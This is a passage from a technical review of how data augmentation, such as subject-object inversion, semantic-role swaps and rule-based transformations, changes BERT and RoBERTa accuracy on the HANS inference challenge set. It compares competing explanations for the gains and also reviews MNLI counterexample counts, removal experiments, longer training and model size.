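DA could only guess, because it has no access to word order. ESIM and the transformer seem to have learned the difference between subject and object almost perfectly, but they could instead have recognised the reversed passives by their absurdity. Kim and colleagues also trained a model that saw only the hypothesis, and it must have done this, since it got 96% of the reversed passives right with no premise to compare them with.

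To remove this clue, they swapped the names of people in claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. For example, "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name" is false but no less plausible than the true version. The hypothesis-only model got 16% of these swapped claims right. After training on 3,154 of them, ESIM scored 62% and the transformer 75%. The test had only 69 examples, and the training data contained far fewer swapped names than reversed passives, so absurdity may not explain the whole difference.

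The inverted MNLI sentences have the same flaw, but it matters less for Min and colleagues' conclusions because they tested on HANS, which controls for plausibility. A BERT that had only learned to reject absurd hypotheses would not have scored any better on it.

### Swapping by semantic role

The inversion program handles only sentences with one structure. *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) made the swap more widely applicable. Its system labels who does what to whom in a sentence and exchanges the contents of the agent and patient roles. A language model fine-tuned for this task then writes the new sentence. This works for any sentence that has both roles.

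They compared their swaps with those of Min and colleagues by adding each set to SNLI and fine-tuning RoBERTa-base 20 times. They added 10,987 pairs, about 2% of SNLI, and used the original hypothesis as the premise in both cases.

| Training data | SNLI test | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.1% | 99.0% | 30.5% | 64.7% |
| SNLI + inversion by syntax | 91.0% | 95.8% | 39.2% | 67.5% |
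| SNLI + swaps by semantic role | 91.1% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 70.5% |

Ross and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to its wider range of sentences. They may be right, but the method also moved RoBERTa much further towards predicting "non-entailment". RoBERTa gained 29.2 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 17.7 on entailed ones, for a net improvement on HANS of 5.8 points, 3.0 more than with the older method. They did not test a mixture with entailed passives, which had given the better overall result with BERT.

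Syntactic inversion also improved accuracy much less here than in the original experiment. Averaged over the three heuristics, 1,215 inverted pairs had raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 0.15 to 0.38. With RoBERTa and SNLI, nine times as many pairs raised it from 0.31 to 0.39. The model and the training corpus both changed, so it's impossible to tell which was responsible. The finding that a few hundred examples are enough comes from BERT and MNLI and may not hold for other models or corpora.

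Researchers have since used argument swaps to build new datasets as well as to repair old ones. *BioNLI* (2022), for instance, swaps the positions of two entities in conclusions from biomedical abstracts to make hypotheses that the evidence does not support.

### Other transformations, with labels by rule

Sentences can be transformed in many other ways. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a hand-written computer grammar of English to analyse a sentence, change the representation of its meaning and generate a new sentence from the result. Where the grammar allowed several wordings, a language model picked the most natural. The system could transform about a fifth of the pairs in MNLI and SNLI. Li and colleagues tested it on changes of tense, the word "may", passives and clefts (sentences like "It is Alice who is driving a car"), and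 inferred the new labels by rule. For example, if the premise is about the future and the hypothesis about the past, the label becomes neutral.

The results below are for RoBERTa-large on transformed MNLI pairs. The last two rows combine transformations that the training data contained only separately.

| Transformation | Label | Without added pairs | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future premise, past hypothesis | Neutral | 5.4% | 99.1% |
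| "May" in the premise | Neutral | 15.1% | 99.1% |
| Both sentences passive | Unchanged | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| Both sentences cleft | Unchanged | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| Future and past, plus cleft | Neutral | 6.2% | 76.1% |
| Future and past, plus passive | Neutral | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The last two rows appear to show strong carry-over, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model learned something systematic, though they acknowledge that it may have learned only the labelling rule. Three experts checked 100 transformed pairs and agreed with only 76% of the labels that a rule had changed. For instance, the rule for mismatched tenses labels "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating" as neutral, although they contradict each other. A model that matches such labels 99% of the time has learned to answer "neutral" when the tenses differ, rather than to work out whether one sentence follows from the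 other.

Even before it was trained on the added pairs, RoBERTa-large had little trouble when both sentences in a pair were passive. In HANS, one sentence is passive and the other active, so a model has to match the subject of one with the object after "by" in the other.

### Adding structure instead of new pairs

Moosavi and colleagues added no new pairs, which avoids lopsided labels. They wrote the grammatical roles into the existing training sentences. After "Someone takes the drink, then holds it", they appended the verb "takes" with "someone" and "the drink" marked as its two arguments, then did the same for "holds". They left the test sentences unchanged. The scores are averages over five runs and cover entailed and non-entailed pairs together.

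| Model | Overlap, before and after | Subsequence, before and after | Constituent, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.9%, 69.8% | 52.1%, 53.5% | 56.0%, 58.3% |
| XLNet-base | 70.2%, 71.5% | 53.6%, 55.4% | 66.5%, 66.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 83.3%, 82.1% | 64.6%, 61.8% | 68.1%, 66.3% |

BERT gained 6.9 points on the overlap group, about half the gain from the 1,215 inversions on the same measure and less than the 7.8-point standard deviation across the baseline runs. RoBERTa did slightly worse with the added structure than without it.

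The method had a clearer effect on SWAG, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a sentence from four options. Moosavi and colleagues replaced one of the wrong continuations with a copy of the original sentence that had its subject and object swapped, as in "a key holds up someone". Training with the added structure raised BERT's accuracy on these questions from 27.7%, which is close to guessing, to 47.1%, and RoBERTa's from 49.1% to 60.9%. Accuracy on ordinary SWAG questions fell by about two points for both models.

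Word overlap does not help in answering ordinary SWAG questions, so the models cannot have learned from those data to prefer overlapping answers. The preference must come from somewhere else, perhaps pre-training. This complicates the idea that the heuristics come only from the rarity of counterexamples in MNLI. The result is still compatible with a data gap, because SWAG's training questions also contain few wrong answers that would have discouraged the preference.

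Min, Yang and Wein gave BERT-base an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence, a graph of its concepts and the relations between them, in addition to the text, but this did not help on HANS. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 0.52 with the text alone, 0.47 with the graph written out as text and 0.49 with a separate network to read the graph. The graphs made BERT answer "non-entailment" more often, but not on the right pairs. Comparing results across studies is also risky, because their baseline of 0.52 is 0.05 below the baseline of 0.57 from the 100 earlier runs with much the same set-up. That difference is as large as the gain in BERT's overall score from the 1,215 inversions.

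Syntax can also be built into the model itself. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a component that gives a 7-billion-parameter language model access to parse trees. The researchers rewrote 1,000 gap-filling questions without changing their meaning, for example by turning active sentences into passives. The original model gave the same answer to both versions 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a fine-tuned model without the component and 98.3% for a model with it. Accuracy on the rewritten questions also rose, from 72.3% for the original model to 80.4% for the model with the component. But because every rewrite in this test preserves the meaning, a model that ignored word order would also tend to keep its answer. Only changes that alter the meaning, such as inversion, can expose such a model.

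## Which constructions improve after subject–object inversion

Every inverted pair shows that swapping a sentence's subject and object changes its meaning. HANS covers many other constructions, so its subcases show how far this training carries over. Min and colleagues published results for all 30 subcases only for their best strategy, inversion with the transformed hypothesis, in which each added example pairs an MNLI sentence with its inversion. The scores are averages over 15 runs for this strategy and 100 runs for the baseline trained on MNLI alone.

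### Lexical overlap: large gains except on passives

The table gives BERT's accuracy on the five non-entailed subcases of the overlap group. It includes the highest score from McCoy and colleagues' 100 baseline runs because those runs varied so much.

| Construction | Example of a non-entailed pair | MNLI alone, average | MNLI alone, best run | +101 | +405 | +1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
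| Subject–object swap | The judge saw the actor. → The actor saw the judge. | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge near the actor saw the doctor. → The doctor saw the actor. | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Relative clause | The judge saw the actor who the doctor helped. → The actor saw the doctor. | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Conjunction | The judge saw the actor and the doctor. → The actor saw the doctor. | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
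| Passive | The judge was seen by the actor. → The judge saw the actor. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

With 1,215 inversions, the average run beat the best baseline run on all five constructions, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to luck in training. With 101 inversions, the average run did not beat the best baseline run on any of them.

The perfect score on swaps shows that BERT applied the training to new sentences and vocabulary, but the added pairs already contained this construction. The gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions are better evidence that the training carried over to other constructions. In these three, the premise has an extra noun, and the hypothesis gives at least one noun a different role. In the conjunction example, the judge saw both the actor and the doctor, but in the hypothesis the actor is the one who sees. None of the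 inversion pairs were designed to teach this.

Passives were the exception. Accuracy rose above the baseline range but only to 0.13, and it was higher with 405 inversions than with 1,215.

### The cost on entailed pairs

BERT also began to reject overlap pairs that it had previously labelled correctly.

| Construction | Example of an entailed pair | MNLI alone | +101 | +405 | +1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
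| Untangled relative clause | The judge who the actor saw called the doctor. → The actor saw the judge. | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge near the actor saw the doctor. → The judge saw the doctor. | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Relative clause | The judge that slept saw the actor. → The judge saw the actor. | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Conjunction | The judge saw the actor and the doctor. → The judge saw the doctor. | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
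| Passive | The judge was seen by the actor. → The actor saw the judge. | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These losses account for the fall in average accuracy from 0.96 to 0.77. Accuracy fell most on entailed passives, on which all 100 baseline runs had scored at least 0.99.

Four constructions appear in both tables, so balanced accuracy can measure the net gain for each. For prepositional phrases, balanced accuracy rose from (1.00 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.71 before augmentation to (0.86 + 0.89) / 2 = 0.88 with 1,215 inversions.

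| Construction | Balanced accuracy, MNLI alone | Balanced accuracy, +1,215 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Relative clause | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Conjunction | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Passive | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Whole overlap group | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Subject–object inversion improves BERT's accuracy on prepositional phrases and relative clauses. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on 24 other HANS subcases, its balanced accuracy reached 0.99 and 0.92 on these two constructions. The inversions produced most of that improvement with about a twentieth as many added examples. For conjunctions, accuracy rose by 0.36 on non-entailed pairs but fell by 0.17 on entailed ones. For passives, the inversions reduced accuracy overall.

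This comparison leaves out swaps because HANS has no entailed counterpart for them. The natural counterpart is a sentence paired with itself. In *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, Lu and Datta (2022) replaced every HANS hypothesis with a copy of its premise, so the right answer was always "entailment". BERT trained on MNLI alone got 100% of these pairs right, but BERT trained with inverted pairs got only 64%.

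This error probably comes from the added pairs, in which both sentences use the same words and the label is always "neutral". A sentence paired with itself also has the same words on both sides, whereas most HANS hypotheses leave out part of the premise. Adding some identical pairs labeled "entailment" might correct much of the error. For now, the perfect score on swaps overstates what BERT learned about subjects and objects.

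### Subsequences: one large gain

In the subsequence group, the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise.

| Construction | Example | Correct label | MNLI alone | +405 | +1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause after a verb (NP/S) | The judge heard the actor slept. → The judge heard the actor. | Non-entailment | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | The judge near the actor slept. → The actor slept. | Non-entailment | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
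| Relative clause on subject | The judge that saw the actor slept. → The actor slept. | Non-entailment | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Shortened relative clause (MV/RR) | The judge paid in the office slept. → The judge paid in the office. | Non-entailment | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Opening clause without a comma (NP/Z) | Before the judge left the actor slept. → The judge left the actor. | Non-entailment | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
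| Relative clause on object | The judge saw the actor that slept. → The judge saw the actor. | Entailment | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Prepositional phrase on object | The judge saw the actor near the doctor. → The judge saw the actor. | Entailment | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Conjunction | The judge and the actor slept. → The actor slept. | Entailment | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Adjective | Happy judges saw the actor. → Judges saw the actor. | Entailment | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
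| Understood object | The judge read the book. → The judge read. | Entailment | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 1,215 inversions, average accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.23 on the non-entailed pairs and fell from 0.99 to 0.85 on the entailed ones. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, so most of the change came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

More than half of the gain on non-entailed pairs came from the NP/S construction. BERT's score on it rose from 0.02 to 0.50, while no baseline run scored above 0.05. But two entailed constructions look very similar to it. The premises "The judge saw the actor that slept" and "The judge saw the actor near the doctor" also begin with their hypothesis, "The judge saw the actor". BERT got worse on both constructions. Balanced accuracy, computed from the NP/S score and the average of the two entailed scores, rose from 0.51 before augmentation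 to 0.63 after. BERT had therefore learned something about the difference, but much less than one would conclude from the NP/S score alone.

The NP/Z score also rose above its baseline maximum of 0.13. The other three non-entailed constructions stayed within their baseline ranges. For example, one run trained on MNLI alone scored 0.35 on prepositional phrases attached to the subject, well above the 0.23 that BERT averaged after augmentation.

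### Constituents: almost no change

In the constituent group, each hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. Each non-entailed subcase has an entailed counterpart that differs mainly in one word, such as "because" instead of "unless".

| Contrast | Example of a non-entailed pair | Non-entailed, before and after | Entailed, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
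| Clause under a preposition: "unless" and "because" | Unless the judge slept, the actor ran. → The judge slept. | 0.41, 0.49 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Clause outside it: "unless" and "although" | Unless the judge slept, the actor ran. → The actor ran. | 0.00, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Clause under a verb: "said" and "remembered" | The judge said that the actor slept. → The actor slept. | 0.17, 0.22 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.58, 0.60 |
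| "Or" and "and" between clauses | The judge slept, or the actor ran. → The actor ran. | 0.01, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Adverbs: "probably" and "certainly" | Probably the judge slept. → The judge slept. | 0.06, 0.13 | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.55 |

Over the whole group, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 0.13 to 0.18 and balanced accuracy from 0.56 to about 0.58. On the first four contrasts, some individual baseline runs matched or beat the augmented average. One baseline run, trained without any added pairs, scored 0.70 on clauses under a preposition.

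The lack of improvement is not strong evidence against the Missed Connection Hypothesis. Telling "probably" from "certainly" depends more on word meanings than on the roles of the nouns, and the inversions provide no information about such adverbs. BERT can use the difference after other training, since it scored 0.84 and 0.96 on the two kinds of adverb in the experiment with 24 other HANS subcases. But the constituent scores show that training on inversions did not make BERT rely less on word overlap in general.

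### The case for abstract syntax

Min and colleagues conclude that the inversions led BERT to use abstract syntactic representations it already had, which encode grammatical roles independently of particular words or sentence patterns. Their main argument is that a single transformation improved BERT's performance on several constructions. If BERT had only learned to recognise inverted sentences, it should not have improved on relative clauses.

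They make an exception for passives, which they suspect BERT did not learn to represent well in pre-training. This explanation conflicts with *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022), in which BERT learned where to place invented nouns in active sentences and then placed them almost perfectly in passive ones.

The results for prepositional phrases and relative clauses suggest that BERT uses information about roles. A model without access to word order could not identify the subject of "The judge near the actor saw the doctor." But a model can use word order without using grammar, and two simpler explanations are possible.

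### A shift in the decision boundary

Lu and Datta argue that training on the inversions mainly weakened BERT's link between shared words and "entailment", which moved the boundary between the model's two answers. In their view, BERT did not learn any more about word order from the inversions.

Their evidence comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who contributed to it. Applied to a language model, the players are usually the words of the input. Lu and Datta gave each word two features, one for its presence and one for its position, so an input of *n* words has 2*n* features. The contribution of feature *i* is:

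contribution of *i* = Σ [ |S|! (2n − |S| − 1)! / (2n)! ] × [ f(S with *i*) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The function f is the model's probability for "entailment" minus its probability for "non-entailment" when only the features in S are intact. Lu and Datta removed a word's presence by replacing the word with another that fits the template. They removed its position by shuffling it with the other words whose positions were not fixed. Positive contributions push the model towards "entailment" and negative ones towards "non-entailment".

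BERT trained on MNLI alone was compared with two other versions, one with the inversions added to its training set and one with extra training on MNLI examples that a simple bag-of-words model could not learn reliably. The table gives the total contributions of presence and position, averaged over the HANS templates with each label.

| Training | Non-entailed: presence | Non-entailed: position | Entailed: presence | Entailed: position |
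|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI alone | 1.01 | −0.60 | 1.26 | −0.37 |
| With inversions | 0.36 | −0.58 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| With extra training on hard examples | 0.37 | −0.69 | 0.89 | −0.22 |

On the non-entailed templates, the inversions greatly reduced the contribution of shared words but hardly changed the contribution of word order. Lu and Datta found the same on the swap template, even though the model labelled every pair in it correctly. They designed the test with identical sentences to check their explanation, and the score of 64% supports it. The model with extra training on hard examples scored 94%.

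The results on entailed templates weaken Lu and Datta's conclusion. Accuracy depends on whether word order affects entailed and non-entailed pairs differently. Before augmentation, the contribution of position was −0.37 for entailed pairs and −0.60 for non-entailed pairs, a difference of 0.23. With the inversions, the contributions were −0.09 and −0.58, a difference of 0.49, about the same as the 0.47 for the model that Lu and Datta consider sounder. Word order therefore did more to separate the two labels after the inversions. Lu and Datta mention the change on entailed templates but think a shift in the boundary could also explain it.

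Balanced accuracy cannot settle this disagreement because it can rise when only a model's decision boundary moves, although it does detect a model that predicts "non-entailment" indiscriminately. Suppose BERT already scored entailed pairs higher than non-entailed ones, but scored both high enough to predict "entailment". Raising the boundary would then improve balanced accuracy without improving the scores. A better check would be how often each model scores an entailed pair higher than a non-entailed one, which does not depend on the boundary.

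### A rule about word order

BERT might also have learned a word-order rule that requires no knowledge of grammatical roles. For a hypothesis with a subject, verb and object, the rule would be to answer "non-entailment" if the subject comes after the verb in the premise or the object comes before it. This explanation is an inference from the published scores, and Min and colleagues do not propose it.

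Every inverted pair fits the rule, because inversion moves both nouns to the other side of the verb. The rule would also replace the lexical overlap heuristic with the narrower heuristic that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words *in the same order*.

The next table shows how often BERT predicted "non-entailment" on the ten overlap subcases, before and after training with the 1,215 inversions. The second column shows the result of applying the rule to the example sentences above.

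| Subcase | Order kept? | Correct answer | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | No | Non-entailment | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Relative clause | No | Non-entailment | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Prepositional phrase | No | Non-entailment | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Conjunction | No | Non-entailment | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Passive | No | Entailment | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
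| Untangled relative clause | No | Entailment | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Conjunction | Yes | Entailment | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Prepositional phrase | Yes | Entailment | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Passive | Yes | Non-entailment | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Relative clause | Yes | Entailment | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

BERT's rejection rate rose more in each of the six subcases that change the order of the nouns than in any of the four that keep it. Noun order predicts these increases better than the correct answer does. For example, the rate rose much more for entailed passives, where the nouns swap places, than for non-entailed passives, where they do not.

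The results on passive sentences are also evidence against the explanation that BERT simply could not distinguish who did what. In that case, it would treat entailed and non-entailed pairs alike, and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.50. Balanced accuracy was below that, at 0.40, with 1,215 inversions, but with 405 inversions it was 0.48, which is close to what this explanation predicts.

The rule also explains why most of the improvement was in the overlap group. A subsequence or constituent of the premise always has its words in the original order, so a model that followed the rule would still answer "entailment" for those two groups.

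Some results do not fit:

- NP/S pairs keep the order, but BERT's rate of "non-entailment" answers rose by 0.48.
- Relative clauses on objects also keep the order, but the rate rose by 0.28.
- Entailed conjunctions in the overlap group keep the order, but BERT rejected 34% of them.
- Entailed passives and untangled relative clauses break the order, but BERT still labelled 67% and 76% of them correctly.

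The last point is the most serious objection. A model that strictly followed the rule would get both of those subcases wrong. It would be right on only 4 of the 15 non-entailed subcases and 13 of the 15 entailed ones, so it would score 0.57 on the whole of HANS. That is no better than BERT trained on MNLI alone, while BERT with 1,215 inversions averaged 0.62. At most, then, the rule influenced BERT's answers alongside other information. The subcase scores may also hide some variation, since McCoy and colleagues used several versions of some templates and printed only one example of each. An added phrase might follow the subject in one version and the object in another, and the order of the nouns might differ too.

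### Related evidence from other training data

Untangled relative clauses were also difficult for models in the experiments by McCoy and colleagues that withheld some HANS subcases from training. BERT's accuracy on them fell from 0.98 to 0.20 when they were withheld, while it scored 1.00 on withheld swaps in the same experiment. A rule about word order would explain both of BERT's results, but not why DA, which has no access to word order, fell almost as far, from 0.97 to 0.34. Other relative clauses in the training data were labeled "non-entailment", so both models may have treated "who" as a sign of that label.

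Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, tested word order more broadly. They trained BERT-base on SNLI, MNLI and HANS, then tested it on sentences with two nouns swapped. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs.

| Construction | Example | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The cup was dropped by the girl. → The girl was dropped by the cup. | 43.5% | 85.6% |
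| Verb with two objects or an object and a recipient | The woman gave the book to the child. → The woman gave the child to the book. | 7.0% | 66.0% |

BERT scored 83.3% on active sentences with only a subject and an object. Asami and Sugawara conclude that its sensitivity to word order may be limited to such sentences. This is the closest published support for the rule, although they trained the model on HANS examples rather than inversions.

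The 7.0% fits the rule well, because the two nouns that change places both follow the verb, leaving the subject before it and the objects after it. The passives fit less well. The subject of the hypothesis follows the verb in the premise, so a model that followed the rule should reject these pairs, but BERT rejected fewer than half. Adding 800 training examples similar to the passives and to the sentences with "gave" raised BERT's overall agreement with people's answers from 74.3% to 84.3%. Better data can therefore correct at least some of these errors, though the examples resembled the test too closely to show that the improvement generalizes.

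People sometimes rely on word order in a similar way. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviews research on the idea that people analyse sentences only as fully as a task requires, and finds the evidence mixed. In one of the original findings, people who read "The dog was bitten by the man" often thought the dog did the biting. BERT makes the same error when it accepts "The judge saw the actor" after reading that the judge was seen by the actor. People's score of 85.6% on passives suggests that they make this error much less often than BERT.

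### A test to separate grammar from word order

The passives in HANS cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because Min and colleagues expect BERT to fail on passives and the word-order rule implies the same failure. A better test would use another construction that changes the order of the nouns, such as cleft sentences, which begin with "It was" and can put either the subject or the object first.

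| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer from grammar | Answer from word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the judge that saw the actor. | The judge saw the actor. | Entailment | Entailment |
| It was the judge that saw the actor. | The actor saw the judge. | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| It was the actor that the judge saw. | The judge saw the actor. | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| It was the actor that the judge saw. | The actor saw the judge. | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |

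The third pair matters most because a BERT that had learned to use grammatical roles would accept it, while one that followed the word-order rule would reject it because the actor comes before "saw". The fourth pair is needed as a check because the original BERT would probably get the third right just by answering "entailment" to everything. The first two pairs would reveal a general shift towards "non-entailment", which would lower accuracy on the first pair as well as the third. HANS already contains half of this test. Its untangled relative clauses have the same order of nouns as the third pair, but they have no non-entailed counterpart.

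The true and reversed passives that Kim and colleagues built as training data would make a useful second test. Given "The judge saw the actor", a model that followed the word-order rule would reject the true passive "The actor was seen by the judge" and accept the reversed passive "The judge was seen by the actor". Both answers are wrong, so its balanced accuracy would be near 0. A model that could not interpret passives would score about 0.50, and one that understood them would score close to 1.00. The models would have to train on inversions alone, because either kind of passive in the training data could teach them the answers directly.

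## Counterexamples already in MNLI: counts, removal, reweighting and repeated runs

Adding inverted and passive sentences to MNLI raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS from 57% to as much as 65%. Other researchers have reached similar or higher scores without adding any examples, by training longer, using a larger model or giving more weight to unusual pairs already in MNLI. MNLI therefore cannot lack counterexamples altogether, and the data-gap explanation needs to be more precise.

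### How many counterexamples there are

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies and counted how often its answer was right.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 11% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 5% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5% |

Because the heuristics are nested, each row includes the rows below it. Subtracting the overlaps leaves 189 pairs that contradict only the lexical overlap heuristic, 14 that contradict the subsequence heuristic but not the constituent one, and 58 that contradict all three. BERT's average scores on the matching non-entailed groups of HANS were 28%, 5% and 13%, which rank in the same order as the counts. We would expect this if BERT learned from the counterexamples in its training data, but three groups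 are too few to establish a connection.

The 261 counterexamples make up about 0.07% of the training set, and about half of them may do little to discourage the heuristic. In 133, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, while still treating overlap as entailment everywhere else. That rule does not help on HANS, whose published templates contain no negation. The other 128 include pairs that depend on syntax, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

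Tu and colleagues count 727 counterexamples in the same corpus, nearly three times as many. They count every non-entailed pair whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, and class 85% of these as lexical overlap cases. McCoy and colleagues do not spell out their counting rule, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. It may be small decisions, such as whether "The" matches "the" or how to treat punctuation. A third count suggests that such decisions matter. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found 782 such pairs in a selection of about 66,000 MNLI pairs, more than Tu and colleagues found in the entire training set.

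### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues tested whether these rare pairs matter by removing them before fine-tuning. They ranked all non-entailed MNLI pairs by overlap, the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and removed increasing numbers of pairs from the top of the list. As a control, they removed the same numbers of pairs at random.

Random removal did not affect accuracy on HANS, while removing high-overlap pairs lowered it significantly for every model. Once 6.4% were removed, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

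That 6.4% covers far more than the 727 strict counterexamples. If it is a share of the whole training set, it is about 25,000 pairs, and in most of them the hypothesis has at least one word that the premise lacks. Removing so many also makes the shortcut more reliable, because nearly all the remaining pairs with high overlap are entailed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that non-entailed pairs with high overlap limit BERT's reliance on the heuristic, but it does not show that a few hundred of them are enough.

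A related experiment on paraphrases removed far fewer examples. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on several datasets at once, including Quora Question Pairs (364,000 pairs of questions), and tested it on the challenge dataset PAWS. They then removed the 228 question pairs, less than 0.1% of the total, that had exactly the same words but different meanings. Accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after removing the same number of pairs at random. Accuracy on ordinary question pairs stayed at 91.3%.

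### Longer training

Rare pairs take longer to learn. Tu and colleagues tracked BERT-base on non-entailed MNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around the tenth epoch, while accuracy on MNLI as a whole levelled off around the fifth. Training error on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. This would explain why BERT's HANS accuracy keeps rising after its MNLI accuracy has levelled off. With up to 20 epochs of training, BERT-base averaged 62.5% on HANS, about the same as when 1,215 inversions were added and it was trained for the usual three epochs.

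HANS scores depend on more than the number of epochs. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI with two training programs. The model averaged 54.0% on HANS with a widely used program and 69% with the paper's own. The next table compares results across studies for BERT-base fine-tuned only on MNLI.

| Study | Epochs | Runs | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
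| Ravuru and Srivastava | Up to 5 | 3 | 52.4% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 3 | 100 | 57% |
| Tu and colleagues | Up to 20 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Rajaee and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 63.9% |
| Rajaee and colleagues | 20 | 3 | 65.8% |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | 4 | 16 | 69% |

The scores range from 52% to 69% for the same model and data. When Rajaee and colleagues increased training from 3 epochs to 20, accuracy rose by only two points. That is less than the difference between their three-epoch baseline and that of McCoy and colleagues. Batch size, the number of examples per training step, may explain the lowest score. Ravuru and Srivastava used batches of 1,024, so five epochs gave BERT only about 1,900 updates, compared with about 37,000 for three epochs with the usual batches of 32.

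The highest score in the table, reached without added data, is above the 65% that BERT reached with the best mixture of inversions and passives. Adding that mixture might still have raised this higher baseline.

### Larger models

Larger models learn more from the same corpus. All the scores below are for HANS as a whole after fine-tuning on MNLI alone.

| Model | Parameters | Tu and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | Bhargava and colleagues, own program |
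|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | – | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT-small | 29 million | – | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | – | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 62.5% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 71.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 74.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 77.1% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | – | 66.6% | 69.2% |

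BERT models smaller than BERT-base hardly improved on chance. But size alone does not explain the results. ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same parameters in every layer, has about a quarter as many parameters as BERT-medium but did much better. RoBERTa-base has the same design as BERT-base, but its developers pre-trained it on about ten times as much text.

Pre-training is essential. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI from random weights, it scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS. They conclude that pre-training helps a model learn from rare examples but does not let it extrapolate to patterns missing from its training data. Their main evidence is the removal experiment, in which pre-trained models lost most of their advantage when the high-overlap pairs were gone.

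Their scores for the three groups of HANS support only part of this conclusion. These figures cover entailed and non-entailed pairs together.

| Model and training data | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, MNLI | 75.8% | 52.7% | 59.1% |
| BERT-base, MNLI and related datasets | 89.5% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| RoBERTa-base, MNLI | 88.5% | 63.9% | 70.0% |

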